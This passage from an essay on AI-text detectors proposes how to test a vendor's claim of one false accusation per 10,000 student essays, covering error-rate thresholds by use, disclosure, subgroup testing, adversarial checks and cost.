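How low an error rate has to be is a separate question from how to measure it. Jabarian and Imas want a higher threshold where false accusations do more harm. In an addendum to its report, PCAST agreed that the acceptable error rate depends on context.

Suppose a publisher uses a detector to decide which of 1,000 human-written manuscripts an editor should read twice. At a false positive rate of 2%, the editor rereads about 20 manuscripts unnecessarily. If a university uses the same detector to start disciplinary cases, about 20 of every 1,000 honest students face an accusation. A single limit on the false positive rate would be either needlessly strict for the publisher or far too loose for the university.

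A term like "near-perfect" can obscure the choice of limit on the false positive rate. Puccetti uses it for techniques that flag only a "negligible number" of human texts. In the study's illustrative scoring system, such techniques must have a detection rate above 99% at a false positive rate of 1%. At a university with 50,000 essays a year, that would mean hundreds of false flags. Puccetti chose 1% because most research papers use it, but notes that workshop participants suggested a lower limit and suggests that providers with heavy traffic might need one in a million.

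Traffic is a sensible criterion for a platform that wants to limit its total errors, but a poor one for protecting individuals, because a false accusation harms a student as much at a small college as at a large one.

The objection to limits by use is that buyers don't keep to the intended use. A university may buy a detector to help teachers decide whom to talk to and then rely on its score in a hearing, as seems to have happened at Washington State University. A vendor can't prevent this, but it can state which use its evidence supports. The university can also require other evidence, such as drafts or an interview, before it accuses anyone.

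### Disclosure

Another option is to require vendors to publish their test results and let buyers decide. The biometric standard takes roughly this approach, covering testing and reporting but leaving the acceptable error rate to others. PCAST recommended a similar fallback for firearms analysis. It thought the method fell short of scientific validity, but wanted courts that admitted it anyway to hear the error rates.

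Disclosure takes little effort, doesn't require a regulator to choose a number, and lets outsiders find mistakes. When Opace corrected its claim of "zero false positives", it also gave the size and makeup of its test collection, so readers can see why the old figure was wrong, which they could not have done from the claim alone.

Many users can't judge the disclosed figures, and a teacher may mistake a false positive rate of 1% for a 99% chance that a flagged essay is AI-generated. Kaye raises a related question about whether a false positive rate is enough to convey the value of a positive forensic finding. Disclosure works better if people with statistical training, such as staff in a university's testing office, read the results before teachers see a score.

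Google objects for a different reason, arguing that public detectors help attackers get around a watermark, especially if they show confidence levels and methods. As with query limits, that is a good reason to restrict results for single files but not to withhold an overall error rate.

Parts of the three positions can be combined for a detector that universities use to accuse students. The vendor has to count errors because there is no valid way to calculate the error rate. The limit on errors should reflect the harm of a false accusation, and the university needs the full results to check that the limit applies to its own students.

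### A test for one false accusation in 10,000

Suppose a vendor claims that its detector falsely accuses one student per 10,000 essays. The test below applies the principles of the biometric standard, PCAST and the Code to that claim. None of them prescribes this test, and its numbers are a judgment about what would be convincing.

The vendor should first restate its claim about false accusations as a false positive rate of at most one flag per 10,000 essays that students wrote without AI, because the detector only flags essays and people make the accusations. The vendor should also specify which label counts as a flag. If the detector has a "mixed" label that teachers might treat as evidence, the vendor should report a separate test result for it.

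By the rule of three, about 30,000 human-written essays without a false flag would support a claimed false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. But a detector whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing this test, and even one with half that rate would usually fail. A larger test can allow a few errors and still keep the 95% upper confidence bound below 1 in 10,000.

| Essays | False flags allowed | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 20,000 | If it is 1 in 50,000 |
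|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 63,000 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 87% |
| 120,000 | 6 | 5% | 61% | 99% |

A reasonable test would use 120,000 essays and allow at most six false flags. A detector with one-fifth of the claimed false-flag rate would almost always pass, while one that only just meets the claim would rarely pass. Each essay should come from a different student, so that one unusual writer can't cause several of the false flags.

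The essays should be real coursework written before 2022, from many schools and universities and in a range of subjects and lengths. They should come from private archives that the vendor has never seen. The testers should submit them in the file formats that students use, since conversion errors can cause false flags.

A low average false positive rate (FPR) can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose a quarter of the essays come from students writing in a second language. A detector with an FPR of 1 in 5,000 for them and 1 in 50,000 for everyone else would have an average of about 1 in 15,000. The vendor's claim would be true overall, but second-language students would face twice the claimed risk. The test should therefore include at least 30,000 essays by these students and report their results separately. If none were falsely flagged, the claim would hold for this group too. If one were,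 the upper bound would be about 1 in 6,300, and the vendor should publish that next to the overall figure.

This evidence covers only English. For each additional language, the vendor needs another 30,000 essays without a false flag or has to make a weaker claim.

Essays from 2019 may understate how often a detector flags honest work today, because students in 2026 have been reading chatbot prose for years and some may have picked up its habits. The testers should add about 3,000 recent essays that students wrote under supervision without AI. That is too few to confirm a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but if the rate had risen to 1 in 1,000, the test would have a 95% chance of producing at least one false flag.

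The vendor should fix the detector's version, threshold and labels before the test begins, and the testers shouldn't adjust them afterwards. The vendor needs a separate collection of texts to set the threshold, and a low false positive rate requires a large one. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, only about ten essays would score above the threshold even in a collection of 100,000 human essays.

A program that never flags anything would pass every part of the test so far, so the testers should also run the detector, at the same threshold, on 1,000 essays from each of five current AI models. That is enough to measure the detection rate for each model to within about three percentage points.

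A complete published result might read "4 false flags in 120,000 essays, an FPR of 1 in 30,000, with a 95% upper bound of 1 in 13,000". The vendor should also give these three figures for each main group of students, along with the detection rates and the dates and sources of the essays.

For a claim about false accusations, the relevant attacks are those that get a student's own essay flagged. A malicious classmate with access to a shared file could insert hidden characters, which made some detectors flag nearly every human document in Shill and Nandi's tests. A student who paraphrases an AI essay to avoid detection makes the detector miss more AI text, but this doesn't affect the claim about false accusations.

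The testers should hire specialists who did not build the detector, give them the same access as a paying customer, and allow them four weeks to try to get 300 human essays flagged without visibly changing them. The specialists should also try to get AI essays past the detector, since a university will want to know whether that can be done. The report should state the number of queries and the success rate for each attack. Separately, the testers should make three harmless changes, such as correcting spelling, converting the file and changing the formatting, each to 3,000 human essays, to see whether ordinary software causes false flags.

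A vendor should repeat the main test whenever it changes the model or the threshold. Opace withdrew a claim of no false positives on 116 human texts because the claim described a version of its model that Opace no longer shipped. An independent laboratory should hold the test essays and tell the vendor only the totals, because a vendor that saw the flagged essays could train on them. The laboratory should also replace some of the essays every year.

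The vendor also has to publish failed tests. A detector with a true false positive rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the vendor releases 12 versions with that rate in a year and each gets a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 46%.

### What the test would cost

The prices and working hours in this estimate are assumptions, but they show which parts are expensive.

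| Part of the test | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and anonymizing 120,000 archived essays | 1,500 hours at $50 | $75,000 |
| 3,000 recent essays written under supervision | $40 each | $120,000 |
| Running the detector on 137,000 texts | 5 cents each | $7,000 |
| Checking 500 archived essays for damaged text and wrong labels | 15 minutes each at $50 an hour | $6,000 |
| Two attackers for four weeks | 320 hours at $100 | $32,000 |
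| Total | | about $240,000 |

Running the detector is one of the cheapest parts of the test. Half the money goes to the 3,000 supervised essays, because each one needs a student's time. Retesting a new version on the same essays would cost around $7,000, plus whatever the laboratory spends on new essays and attacks.

This is a small expense for a large vendor. Turnitin checked 38 million submissions in its detector's first six weeks, so the whole test would have cost it less than a cent per submission. A small vendor may not be able to afford it, but could test 3,000 archived essays for a few thousand dollars at the same rates. If the detector flagged none of them, the vendor could claim an FPR below 1 in 1,000.
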